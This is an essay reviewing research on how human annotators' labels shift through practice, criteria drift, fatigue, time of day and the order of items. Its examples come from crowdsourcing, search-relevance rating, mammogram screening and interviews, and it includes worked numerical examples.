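The raters got faster. Their average time per dialogue fell 11%, from 6.56 minutes in the first round to 5.86 in the last. Some of that could be memory, since they had seen these dialogues about two weeks earlier. But their times also fell steadily during the main round, when every dialogue was new.

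Raters changed many of their labels the second time. On average across the techniques, they kept 65% of their original labels. They kept about 75% for techniques with an obvious outward sign, such as showing disappointment, but only 41% for "liking", a vaguer category. The total number of labels barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, so raters added about as many as they dropped.

Markiewicz and colleagues think that raters were replacing broad, intuitive categories with more precise ones. Use of "liking" fell by 25% and use of "labeling", the technique of attaching a label to the target, rose by 46%, which looks like a change in the rule raters applied. However, the three most common substitutions account for only 36 changes in total, and if raters kept 65% of all their labels, they dropped more than 600. Most of the changes therefore followed no pattern that the study identified, and many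 may have been chance.

The experts changed in a different way from the others.

| | Experts, first round | Experts, last round | Non-experts, first round | Non-experts, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques per dialogue | 2.06 | 2.29 | 2.68 | 2.51 |
| Intentions per dialogue | 1.49 | 1.91 | 1.69 | 1.62 |
| Reactions per dialogue | 1.40 | 1.83 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| Consequences per dialogue | 2.28 | 3.27 | 2.45 | 2.51 |
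| Agreement between raters (alpha) | 0.383 | 0.405 | 0.290 | 0.286 |

Alpha is a measure of agreement corrected for chance, like kappa, and here it gives partial credit when two raters' lists of techniques overlap. In the last round, the experts wrote down more intentions, reactions and consequences and agreed with each other slightly more. The non-experts barely changed in either respect. Experts were also more consistent with their own earlier labels, with an alpha of 0.51 compared with 0.39 for non-experts. Perhaps people who already know a field can connect what they notice to what they know, while beginners need someone to explain it. Across all 25 raters, agreement rose only from 0.319 to 0.327, which was not statistically significant.

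The researchers also gave language models each set of labels, either as examples in a prompt or as fine-tuning data, counting only techniques that at least three of the five raters had chosen. They scored each model by how much its lists of techniques overlapped with the raters' lists for the main dialogues, where 1 is a perfect match. With 30 labelled dialogues in its prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.521 with the early labels and 0.536 with the later ones. With three examples, there was practically no difference. A smaller, fine-tuned model scored 0.268 with the early labels and 0.275 with the later ones. When the researchers counted any technique that at least two raters had chosen, the advantage of the later labels was negligible.

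These gains would be modest evidence of better labels, but the calibration session between the first and main rounds weakens that evidence. The session used no dialogues as examples, so raters did not learn from it how to label any particular text, but it could have set conventions for using a category or filling in a field. Because the main and final rounds both came after the session, the final labels would match the main labels better than the first labels did even if raters had only adopted new conventions. The session could also explain part of the change in the labels themselves. Having the raters repeat some dialogues straight after the session, before the main work began, would have separated its effect from that of practice.

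The lack of gold labels is the more serious weakness. The researchers acknowledge that they can't call an increase or decrease in any label an improvement without further evidence. They looked for that evidence in the written answers, which a language model sorted with the round hidden and experts then checked. About 44% of the descriptions of consequences became broader and 23% became narrower, and more of them gained detail than lost it. The answers probably became richer, but people tend to notice more when they read a dialogue a second time, and a longer list of consequences isn't necessarily more accurate.

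The raters' own reports are mixed. They felt more competent and more certain of their answers, and in interviews they described the boundaries between techniques as clearer, although one found the later texts more ambiguous. But their average score on a standard workload questionnaire rose from 50.8 to 60.6, with more effort and frustration, and they rated their own performance lower. Markiewicz and colleagues interpret this as a stage of learning in which people become aware of their mistakes, but four weeks of repetitive work could produce the same scores. Their interpretation is also hard to disprove if both rising confidence and falling satisfaction count as signs of learning.

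The study shows convincingly that raters got faster and that their labels changed. Its results make it plausible that the experts became more competent, but there is little evidence that the non-experts did, apart from their own impressions and somewhat fuller answers.

### Rules that form while people grade

People often don't know exactly what they are looking for until they have seen some cases. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, used the term "concept evolution" for the way a rater's idea of a category, such as "spam" or "travel website", changes as she labels. Someone sorting web pages may count a page about airport parking as travel at first, then change her mind after seeing ten pages from car park operators, so that her earlier labels contradict her later ones. Kulesza and colleagues built tools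 that let people group similar items, then move, merge or split the groups as their idea became clearer. People labelled more consistently with these tools than with ordinary labelling.

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) saw the same thing happen when people graded language models' output. Nine professionals used a tool that suggests criteria for judging a model's answers, asks the user to mark some answers good or bad, and selects automatic checks that match those grades. In the standard task, a language model listed the people, companies and other entities mentioned in each of 100 tweets.

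Five of the nine raters wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad answer they hadn't foreseen, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, had a criterion that the listed entities should be proper nouns. At first they failed any answer with even one exception. After seeing how much the answers varied, both decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns, so an answer with four proper nouns and one ordinary noun would have failed at first and passed later.

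Another participant noticed that the model sometimes copied a hashtag and sometimes gave only the name inside it. The participant had to work out whether the name alone was acceptable, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and describe it as a catch-22, because people need criteria to grade answers but have to grade answers to find out what their criteria are. Grading some examples first helped, and one participant thought everyone should have to look at 20 before choosing criteria. But people who had graded first still refined their criteria later, and some went back to change old grades.

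These participants were free to decide what a good answer was, and each session lasted at most 75 minutes. Hired raters follow someone else's guidelines, so they should have less room to change the rule, but they still have to fill the gaps in the guidelines themselves. Laux and colleagues suggest that people given only a vague standard gradually turn it into a rule of their own. A rater told to flag violent images might end up flagging every image of a bleeding person, because that is quicker than weighing each case. Criteria drift should therefore be largest where the guidelines are vaguest.

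### When the early labels are the wrong ones

If a rater works out the right rule only after a few hundred items, her first labels are less reliable than her later ones. In the invented example below, two raters label the same 100 gold items at the start of a project and again two months later.

| | Rater R | Rater S |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 72 | 65 |
| Wrong, then right | 18 | 10 |
| Right, then wrong | 3 | 10 |
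| Wrong both times | 7 | 15 |
| Agreement with own earlier labels | 79% | 80% |
| Accuracy at the start | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy after two months | 90% | 75% |

Both raters changed about a fifth of their labels, so their intra-rater agreement is almost the same, even though R has learned a great deal and S has learned nothing. With two possible labels, correcting a mistake means changing a label, so a rater whose accuracy goes from a₁ to a₂ can agree with herself on at most 1 − |a₂ − a₁| of the items. For R that limit is 85%.

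High agreement between a rater's earlier and later labels can be a bad sign for the same reason. One of Shankar's participants twice marked an answer as bad without believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier grades. A project that pays or dismisses raters based on how consistently they label would encourage them to do this, and would get stable labels that the raters no longer believe.

Räbiger recommends throwing away the labels from the learning phase or having raters redo them. Throwing them away would remove 20 of every 50 labels in the short sessions, which is a large loss on a small job. Redoing them keeps the items but means repeating the work. Both remedies help only if the rater's later rule is better than the earlier one, and the later rule may be a shortcut, like flagging every image with blood in it.

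Raters can also learn different rules from the same items. In Shankar's study, one participant decided that the model should ignore a name that appeared only as a hashtag, such as #Nike. Another wanted the model to list Nike without the hash sign. With more practice, each could become more consistent and still disagree with the other. This may have happened to the non-experts in the study by Markiewicz and colleagues. They agreed with each other no more after four weeks than after one, though random changes in their labels would give the same result.

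A project can check whether its raters' later labels are better than their earlier ones without building a large set of gold items. It can show an expert both labels for each comment where a rater changed the label, without revealing which came first. The expert would prefer the later label in 18 of R's 21 cases and in about half of S's. Relabelling the early items makes sense if most raters are like R, but if most are like S, it would only replace one set of errors with another.

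## Does fatigue change labels within a working session?

After three hours of flagging threats in online comments, practice may have improved a rater's labels, but she may also be tired or bored. Fatigue could affect her labels in at least three ways.

A rater may notice less as a session goes on. A vigilance decrement is a decline over time in how many rare targets a person detects. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, recount that radar operators in the Second World War began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. In later experiments, air force observers watched a clock hand for two hours to spot when it jumped two places instead of one, and they also got worse after half an hour.

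She may also satisfice, which means making less effort and giving an answer that is good enough instead of the best one she could give. On this task she would probably click "harmless", since most comments are. Or she may have lapses, short periods when her attention fails and she answers more or less at random.

Suppose she labels 1,000 comments, 50 of which are threats. When she is fresh, she catches 45 of them and wrongly flags 19 harmless comments. The table shows what happens if she overlooks ten more threats (falling vigilance), clicks "harmless" on a fifth of the comments without reading them (satisficing), or answers one comment in ten at random (lapses).

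| | Threats caught, of 50 | Harmless comments flagged, of 950 | Total flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 45 | 19 | 64 | 97.6% |
| Falling vigilance | 35 | 19 | 54 | 96.6% |
| Satisficing | 36 | 15 | 51 | 97.1% |
| Lapses | 43 | 65 | 108 | 92.8% |

Falling vigilance and satisficing have almost the same effect on the labels. In both cases, a rater misses about three times as many threats as when she was fresh, but her accuracy drops by a point or less because nearly all the comments are harmless. A project that tracks only overall accuracy could easily miss this. Lapses increase the number of flags, because random clicks push any label towards an even split.

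Timing can help separate the first two. A rater who satisfices should label very quickly and give long runs of the same label, like those found in a Setswana-language labelling project. But long runs are weak evidence of satisficing when one label is rare. If a careful rater flags 6% of comments and labels the rest "harmless", any ten labels in a row will be identical about half the time, compared with 1 time in 512 if both labels were equally common.

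### Fifty tweets at a time

Labels can shift even in a short job. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) analysed labels from 908 American crowdworkers, who each judged a batch of 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The last tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled hate speech, and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled offensive.

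Random answers can't explain both falls. At the start of a batch, raters called about 31% of tweets hateful and 59% offensive, so random clicking would have pushed the hate-speech figure up towards 50%. Satisficing, in which raters answer "no" without thinking, fits better. If they did this 8% of the time by the end, hate-speech labels would fall by 2.5 points and offensive-language labels by 4.7. But raters who had got used to crude language would produce a similar pattern, and distress at the content may also contribute.

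Beck and colleagues suspect fatigue or boredom but say they can't identify the cause from their data. All fifteen people who labelled a batch saw the tweets in the same order, so we can't separate the effect of a tweet's position from that of its content. They also say the randomisation may have failed, in which case the later tweets may have been milder.

Even if the randomisation worked, chance could have put milder tweets near the end. The published significance tests treat all 44,550 labels as independent, although the labels cover only 3,000 tweets. If a third of the variation in labels comes from differences between tweets, the real margin of error is more than twice the published one. The fall in offensive-language labels would then still be statistically significant, but the fall in hate-speech labels would not.

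Comparing two of the experiment's five screen layouts avoids this problem. In one, raters judged all 50 tweets for hate speech and then judged the same tweets for offensive language. In the other, they judged offensive language first. The published estimates imply that raters called about 59% of the tweets offensive when that question came first and 54% when it came second. For hate speech, the corresponding figures were about 33% and 32%. The tweets were the same, so they can't explain these differences, which are consistent with fatigue. However, raters may also find ordinary rudeness less offensive after looking for hate speech in 50 tweets.

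### Nine raters in 2,571

An average can hide large changes in a few people. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, looked for such changes in CIFAR-10H, a record of 2,571 crowdworkers who each sorted 200 small pictures into ten categories, such as cats and ships. They compared each worker's accuracy on the first 100 pictures with their accuracy on the last 100. Eighteen workers' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points, and nine of these workers (0.35% of the total) had passed the attention checks hidden in the task.

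Nine workers is very few, and the underlying accuracy of some of them may not have changed at all. A worker steady at 95% accuracy would show a fall this large by chance less than once in a thousand times, but a worker steady at 85% would show one about once in 50 times. The number of workers who improved by more than ten points would help estimate how many of these falls were due to chance, but Mou and colleagues do not report it. Other workers stayed accurate on the same pictures, so harder pictures do not explain the falls.

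Some individual workers' changes in accuracy are hard to explain by chance. Worker 1004 passed nine of ten attention checks, but their accuracy fell to about 15% around pictures 100 to 120, close to the 10% expected from guessing. It then recovered completely, so this looks like a lapse. Twenty pictures at that level are enough to lower the accuracy for half a session by about 16 points, so comparing the first and second halves can make a short lapse look like a lasting decline. Worker 454, who failed the attention checks, was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then got much worse, which looks more like giving up.

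The researchers used these records to build a system that decides, for each picture, whether to ask a person or use a computer's label. It compares the computer's confidence in its best label with the person's estimated chance of being right at that moment. If the computer is 90% sure and the person is currently right 97% of the time, the system asks the person. If the person's accuracy drops to 80%, it uses the computer's label. A neural network with a running memory estimates the person's accuracy from each new picture and whether the person's last checked answer was correct. When the system doesn't ask the person, it has no new answer to check, so it reuses the last result.

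The main results used real pictures but simulated workers, whose chance of being right at each step came from the records of workers 454, 1004 and 54. The new system raised overall accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points compared with one that assumed constant accuracy. Mou and colleagues then replayed the three workers' actual answers and got gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last was too small to distinguish from chance. They also tested the system on chest X-rays and hate speech, again with simulated people. They exaggerated a daily pattern from a study of tired radiologists for the X-rays and made up the accuracy curves for hate speech.

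The gains came mostly from knowing each worker's pattern in advance. The system had trained on the same accuracy curve that the simulated worker then followed, and withholding all feedback about the worker's answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped somewhat more when the researchers added a slump that the system hadn't seen in training, but still by at most 0.58 points. A labelling project wouldn't have such a curve for a new rater, so these results give little evidence of how well the system would detect that rater's fatigue.

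### Search results at three in the morning

In the Microsoft study *The Crowd is Made of People*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) looked for fatigue in the ordinary work of trained raters. They analysed several hundred thousand labels for Bing search results. The raters chose from five grades, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 (bad) to 100 (perfect). Items appeared in random order within a session, and a break of more than an hour marked the start of a new session.

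Scores rose by 1.09 points for each hour of a session. Consecutive scores also became more alike, and raters spent less time on each label. Thomas and colleagues think tired raters were satisficing, assuming a page was adequate because that was easier than checking it thoroughly. Practice could also explain the faster labeling, and perhaps the smaller variation if raters came to use the scale more consistently, but it doesn't explain the higher scores as easily. Gold items placed at random through the session would show whether the later scores were less accurate.

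The hour of the day affected scores more than the length of the session. Average scores ranged from 3.79 points below the overall mean to 2.71 points above it. They were lowest between 2 and 6 a.m. and higher later in the morning and in the early afternoon. The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for differences between individual raters, so it was not only due to harsher raters working at night. Changes to the search engine usually move scores by a few points at most, so an old version rated at 3 a.m. and a new one rated at noon could get different scores just because of the time of day.

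Tiredness doesn't easily explain both results. If tired raters give higher scores, scores should have been high at three in the morning, but they were low. Scores also rose most within a session at the start and end of the working day, while at night raters became harsher the longer they worked. Thomas and colleagues suggest that mood is involved, since other research has found that people's moods vary over the day in a similar way.

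These raters had studied long guidelines and passed a test, auditors checked their work, and Microsoft paid them by the hour, so they had little reason to rush. The researchers expect larger effects among people with less training who earn more by working faster. The raters differed from one another by much more than any of these shifts. After the researchers allowed for time of day, the middle half of the raters still spanned 15 points.

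### Mammograms in the workshop and the clinic

Reading mammograms is a lot like looking for threats among thousands of harmless comments, and researchers can later check the readings against which women had cancer. Studies of mammogram reading have produced conflicting results. Mou and colleagues cite a study by Alshabibi and colleagues (2020) as evidence that people's performance varies with time. In that study, 197 radiologists read test cases at workshops. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly called normal, was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning.

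In the same study, specificity was back at 81% in mid-afternoon and then down to 74% in the late afternoon, while the share of cancers found did not vary significantly. A steady build-up of fatigue would not produce this pattern. Lunch may have helped, but each radiologist contributed one assessment, so the study compares different people who read at different hours.

The best test comes from England, where two people read every mammogram. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial with 360 readers and almost 1.2 million women. In a randomly chosen half of the batches, the two readers worked in opposite orders. If people miss more cancers late in a batch, this should help, because one reader is fresh for the cases the other sees when tired. It made no difference, with cancer found in 0.88% of women when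 the readers worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order.

But over the first 40 cases in a batch, the share of women the readers wanted to recall for further tests fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. The typical batch had only about 35 cases, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues later used the same data to follow readers through up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. The recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. The share of cancers detected did not change significantly. Accuracy therefore improved, since most of the women whom readers recall are healthy.

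Where the two readers worked in opposite orders, both recalled fewer women as they went on. One reader's last cases were the other's first, so healthier women at the end of a batch can't explain the decline. Beck and colleagues could not make this check with the tweets in their study.

Norwegian data seem to contradict the English result. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, studied 2.9 million readings from routine screening. They estimated that radiologists caught 88.6% of cancers at the tenth case of a batch and 85.9% at the 150th, counting only cancers that at least one of the two readers caught. Specificity rose from 94.8% to 95.9% over the same span.

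The English and Norwegian results may differ less than their headline findings suggest, because the English data don't rule out a decline as large as the Norwegian one. In the English study, the odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five extra cases (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, that compounds to a fall of about 8% in the odds, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. In Norway, the number of cancers that radiologists caught fell by about 10% between the 10th case and the 200th, from 4.0 to 3.6 per thousand readings.

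Signal detection theory offers a way to tell whether readers got worse at recognising cancer or just became more reluctant to recall women. It uses two measures:

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity)

c = −½ [z(sensitivity) + z(1 − specificity)]

Here z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A higher d′ means the reader is better at telling cancers from healthy cases, and a higher c means she wants stronger evidence before she recalls anyone. With the Norwegian figures, d′ is about 2.8 at both the 10th case and the 150th, while c rises from 0.21 to 0.33. The radiologists had raised their threshold but could still tell the cases apart as well as before, so they missed some cancers they would have caught earlier in the session and avoided some false alarms.

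Taylor-Phillips and colleagues offer the same explanation for England, suggesting that readers there start with such a low threshold that raising it mainly affects women with minimal signs of cancer. They also think readers spend less time searching each image as they go on. Other researchers have found that people raise their threshold and search less when targets are rare. In screening, fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, so after a long run of normal images a reader may expect the next to be normal too.

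This may also partly explain why the workshop results differ, since a third of the workshop cases were cancers. The workshop study also measured the hour of the day, not time since a break, and a radiologist who starts at eleven may be fresher than one who has been reading since eight. Routine practice shows a different daily pattern. In the same Norwegian programme, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2020) found in *Time of day and mammographic reader performance* that sensitivity fell and specificity rose over the day.

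Laboratory studies sometimes find much larger declines than studies in clinics do. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) re-analysed six experiments with medical images. Sensitivity fell by 8 points over 100 chest X-rays and by 41 points over 100 chest CT scans. It did not fall significantly in the two shorter mammogram tests, of 27 and about 50 cases, and it rose by 15 points in the 27-case test. The fall for CT scans may be partly because the images scrolled past at a fixed speed. In the clinic, a missed cancer harms a real patient, and readers can stop when they like and keep each mammogram on the screen until they decide.

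Labellers rarely have the same training or reasons to care as clinicians, but most can also set their own pace. Fatigue therefore seems more likely to shift a rater's threshold towards the usual answer than to severely reduce their ability.

### Do breaks and shorter sessions help?

*A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared work schedules in a job much closer to data labelling. Its 72 raters scored about 14,000 recorded answers from the speaking section of TOEFL, an English test, under four schedules that differed in shift length and in how long raters worked before stopping. Experts had already agreed on scores for 5,446 of the answers, which served as gold items.

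Accuracy was high overall, but raters with shorter shifts or shorter sessions were on average more accurate, more consistent and more productive. Those who worked six hours in three two-hour sessions had the best accuracy and consistency. Because the answers had known scores, this is better evidence of a real loss of quality than the Bing results. Two hours may not be the best session length for other tasks, especially ones more monotonous than listening to people speak.

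Reviewing earlier work, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report that breaks reduced the vigilance decrement in several laboratory experiments but not in all of them. They also describe an airport study in which one group of security staff screened bags for 20 minutes at a time and another chose when to stop, up to a limit of one hour. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of simulated weapons and bombs they detected, but staff who chose when to stop felt more engaged.

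In breast screening, readers became more cautious again after breaks. After at least eight hours away, they recalled about 5% of women at first and 3.5% by the 200th case. When shorter breaks of 20 minutes or more were included, they began at 4.7% and ended at 3.2%. Specificity over the first 30 cases was 95.3% after the long breaks and 95.7% when the shorter ones were included, compared with 96.5% late in a session that followed a long break. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), an earlier study of seven readers, found more recalls in the first ten cases after a break of over an hour than in the next ten. These breaks were not randomly assigned, so readers who took long ones may have differed in other ways.

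In a labelling project, a break can therefore change a rater's standard as well as rest her. If she flags more comments for half an hour after each break, a schedule with more breaks will produce more flags, whether or not the extra flags are correct.

Researchers in the two fields give opposite advice. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting screening experts work without interruption for as long as they choose, because their readers made fewer false alarms as they went on and the study detected no increase in missed cancers. Thomas and colleagues suggest limiting how many documents a rater labels in one session or one day. If scores at Bing rise by 1.09 points an hour, they would be about 3.3 points higher at the end of a four-hour session than after one hour. That increase is as large as many of the differences between search engines that the labels are supposed to measure.

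## How far do recent items pull the next judgment?

Suppose a rater would normally label a borderline comment "harmful" half the time and "harmless" the other half. The comment just before it could change that chance in several ways. Her judgment could move towards the previous item (assimilation) or away from it (contrast), as when the borderline comment seems milder after a death threat. The gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a random sequence must even out quickly, leads a rater to expect a different label from the one she has just given.

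The table shows invented chances that she calls the borderline comment harmful. She has labelled the friendly comment harmless and the other two harmful.

| | After a friendly comment | After a mild insult | After a death threat | Correlation between neighbouring labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assimilation | 40% | 55% | 65% | Positive |
| Contrast | 60% | 45% | 35% | Negative |
| Gambler's fallacy | 60% | 40% | 40% | Negative |

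A negative correlation between neighbouring labels could come from either contrast or the gambler's fallacy. Contrast depends on how bad the previous comment was, while the gambler's fallacy depends only on how the rater labelled it. Neighbouring labels will also match more often if similar items happen to be next to each other, so researchers have to adjust for each item's correct label.

### Neighbouring labels in crowdsourced data

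Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, made this adjustment with a regression:

Y_(i,t) = β₀ + β₁Y_(i,t−1) + β₂Gold + η

Here Y_(i,t) is the label that rater i gives to item t, Y_(i,t−1) is the label she gave to the item before it, Gold is the correct label for item t, and η is random error. If β₁ is zero, her previous label doesn't help predict her current one once we know the correct label. A positive β₁ suggests assimilation, and a negative one suggests contrast or the gambler's fallacy. For tasks with two possible labels, the researchers used a logistic version, which predicts the log-odds of a label.

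They applied it to existing data from two such tasks. In one, workers judged whether one sentence follows from another, in batches of 20. In the other, they judged which of two events happened first, in batches of 10. Among workers who got at least 60% of the answers right, β₁ was −0.169 for the first task and −0.567 for the second. If a worker has a 50% chance of giving a certain answer when her previous answer was the other one, her chance of giving it when her previous answer was the same would be 46% in the first task and 36% in the second.

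Careless workers can hide this effect. When the researchers included people who gave the same answer throughout a batch, the coefficient for event order became positive (0.198) and neither result was statistically significant. All ten workers on a batch saw the items in the same order, so the data contain far fewer distinct pairs of neighbouring items than labels. A few misleading items could therefore have affected the estimates because of where they appeared in the order.

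Translation scores showed the opposite pattern. Workers scored sentences in batches of 100, using a 100-point slider to judge how well a machine translation from Spanish kept the meaning of a human translation. Mathur and colleagues rescaled each worker's scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They had no expert scores, so they treated the average from at least 15 good workers as the correct score. They grouped workers by how consistently each one scored repeated sentences and whether the worker marked down deliberately damaged ones. The table shows β₁ for each group.

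| | Whole batch | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good workers | 0.030 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| Moderate workers | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Rejected workers | 0.192 | 0.179 | 0.173 | 0.225 |

When a good worker scored one translation a standard deviation above average, she scored the next one 0.044 standard deviations higher in the first third of the batch and 0.015 higher in the last third. Both effects are small. Mathur and colleagues think the effect shrank because workers needed time to settle on how to use the slider. The rejected workers didn't improve, perhaps because they weren't trying to score accurately. Someone who keeps dragging the slider to roughly the same place will have a high coefficient even if no translation influences their scores.

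The effect may weaken when raters make other judgments in between. In a fourth dataset, workers rated news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were, so six other ratings separated one anger score from the next. Among good workers, β₁ was −0.01, indistinguishable from zero. The dataset was small, though, so a weak effect might not have shown up.

### Fifteen raters with one order

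Averaging several raters' scores doesn't remove the previous item's influence if they all see the items in the same order. Mathur and colleagues grouped translations by whether the previous one had scored low, middling or high. With one worker per translation, translations that followed a high score were rated 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low one. The gap was 0.14 when they averaged five workers' scores, and still 0.12 with fifteen.

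Each score combines the quality of the translation, the pull of the previous translation and the worker's own random error. Averaging the scores of 15 workers makes the random error about four times smaller, but it leaves most of the pull because all 15 have just read the same previous translation. The gap probably shrank a little because the workers disagreed about how good that previous translation was.

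Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each rater a separate random order, so that the same translation follows a good one for some raters and a bad one for others. Suppose a good translation just before an item adds 0.09 to its score and a bad one subtracts 0.09. If 15 raters share an order, their average is off by the full 0.09. If each has a separate order, the typical error in the average is 0.09/√15, or about 0.02, and is as likely to be positive as negative. A project with one rater per item doesn't get this benefit because it has no other scores to average.

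It isn't clear how large the bias was. The top and bottom thirds of a bell-shaped distribution are about 2.2 standard deviations apart on average, so a coefficient of 0.03 implies a gap of about 0.07, much less than the 0.18 found by comparing thirds. The regression probably understates the effect, because the "correct" scores came from people who all saw the same order, so those scores already include some of the bias. The comparison of thirds doesn't adjust for the quality of the second translation, and better translations may have followed good ones by chance.

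Mathur and colleagues expect the previous item to have little effect on comparisons between whole translation systems, since each system's output follows good and bad translations about equally often. Scores for individual sentences are still biased, which matters if developers use them to train an automatic scorer. Someone could also lower a rival system's score by always placing its output after a bad translation.

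### Essays and interviews

*Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (2017) found a larger positive effect in a Chinese university entrance exam. Over five days, 88 raters scored 67,500 short English essays on a 20-point scale. A computer distributed the essays at random, and at least two raters scored each one. The model predicted each score from the student's other English results, the rater, the essay and the share of the rater's previous nine scores that were 16 or higher.

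An essay that followed nine high scores in a row got 1.8 points more than a similar essay that followed none, or 40% of a standard deviation. Runs that long made up only 0.2% of cases. The more typical difference, between following four high scores and following one, was about 0.6 points, which could still matter to a student near the cut-off for a university place.

The effect varied a great deal between raters. Going from no high scores to nine raised the next score by an estimated 4.5 points for the most susceptible rater and by almost nothing for the least susceptible. The effect was smaller for raters who had worked on more big examinations, and larger for those whose scores more often differed so much from a colleague's that a third person had to read the essay.

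But a slow change in severity could produce the same pattern. If a rater is lenient on Tuesday and strict on Wednesday, her high scores will cluster on Tuesday even if no essay affects how she scores the next. Any gradual trend, such as the steady decline in labels over 50 tweets, also makes neighbouring labels more alike. The essay model gives each rater a single severity for all five days, so it can't fully separate the influence of recent essays from slow changes in severity.

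A better test would measure the previous item's quality using other people's scores. If the items are in random order, those scores should predict the rater's next score when the previous item influences it, but not when the rater is just having a lenient day.

Radbruch and Schiprowski (2024), in *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, used this approach on about 37,000 interviews, most for a German study grant and the rest for jobs at a consulting firm. Both organisations assigned candidates to interviewers and time slots almost at random. The researchers measured each candidate's quality by adding up the ratings of two other evaluators.

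Interviewers showed a contrast effect, rating a candidate worse the better the previous one had been. After a "yes" vote, the next candidate was about 15% less likely to get a "yes" for the grant and 40% less likely at the consulting firm. This happened even though interviewers had no quota to fill, and the effect persisted for the grant even though interviewers could revise their ratings after the last interview. The grant programme also gave its interviewers information meant to counter the effect, but this didn't work.

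The gambler's fallacy could produce the same negative correlation, but it fits the details less well. The previous candidate had more influence when the two candidates were similar, for example in gender or field of study. The previous candidate's quality in one aspect also influenced the next candidate's assessment more in that aspect than in others. Expecting a "no" after a "yes" would not explain either pattern. Radbruch and Schiprowski rule out simple versions of the fallacy but accept that a more complicated version could explain some of the results.

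Differences in raters and settings may help explain why essays produce assimilation and interviews contrast. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* notes that small experiments with untrained people usually found contrast, with mediocre essays getting higher marks after poor essays than after good ones. Professional raters at work have shown assimilation in several cases. In 2011, Attali found it in a large standardised test, where it was weaker when more time passed between ratings. Another study found it among gymnastics judges at the 2004 Olympics, where neighbouring scores had a partial correlation of 0.31.

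The essay researchers suggest that people assimilate when items are similar, when they are sure of their judgments, or when they lack the energy to compare items carefully. The interviews don't fit this explanation well, because contrast was strongest between similar candidates. Another study of professional scoring, in an American medical licensing examination, also found contrast. So we can't reliably predict from the raters' training or the similarity of the items whether a new labelling task will produce assimilation or contrast.

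### When early items set the threshold

A rater who scores items one at a time, rather than comparing two side by side, needs a reference point, and the first few items are an obvious source. In *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration*, Scholer, Kelly and colleagues (2013) asked 82 people to judge how relevant documents were to a search topic. One group started with highly relevant documents, another with moderately relevant ones and a third with low-relevance ones. All three then judged the same mixed set. The group that started with low-relevance documents gave the later ones higher scores than the other groups, apparently because they had set a lower threshold for relevance.

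The rest of the batch can have a similar effect. *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification* (Roegiest and Cormack, 2016) describes a laboratory study that placed the same test documents in differently selected batches. People judged these documents relevant 54% of the time when the rest of the batch was chosen at random or consisted of documents a computer was unsure about, but only 42% of the time when it consisted of documents the computer considered likely to be relevant. The difference is almost half a logit, as if the raters had become noticeably more severe.

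A single preceding document can change how people rate the next one. Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz (2015), in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation*, had 220 professional assessors rate documents for 400 Bing queries as "Bad", "Good" or "Perfect". One group rated only a target document for each query, while two other groups first rated a different document for the same query. After a "Good" or "Perfect" document, people tended to give the target the same label. After a "Bad" document, they were less likely to rate the target "Bad" than people who had seen only the target.

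Shokouhi and colleagues suggest that one document hardly changes an assessor's overall standard but makes her expect the next to be similar, whereas a long run of good documents raises her standard. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain the results after "Bad" documents. Different people rated the target with and without an earlier document, so differences in how strictly the groups rated may also have contributed.

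If this account is right, a rater's judgment can move towards the last item and away from the general level of the batch at the same time. The correlation between neighbouring labels could then be close to zero even though both effects are present, and anyone who checks only this correlation would miss them.

Some language models show a similar threshold effect. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave several models, now old, the same documents after either highly relevant or irrelevant ones. Most models scored the documents lower after highly relevant ones, though one did the reverse in the longest batches. The models may have picked this up from human writing, but they don't get tired, so fatigue can't explain the effect in them. Replacing human raters with a model therefore doesn't necessarily remove the influence of order.

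### First impressions of an AI's suggestions

In many labelling projects, people now check labels that a computer has suggested. A rater might distrust later suggestions and reject correct labels if the first few are wrong, or stop checking if the first few are right.

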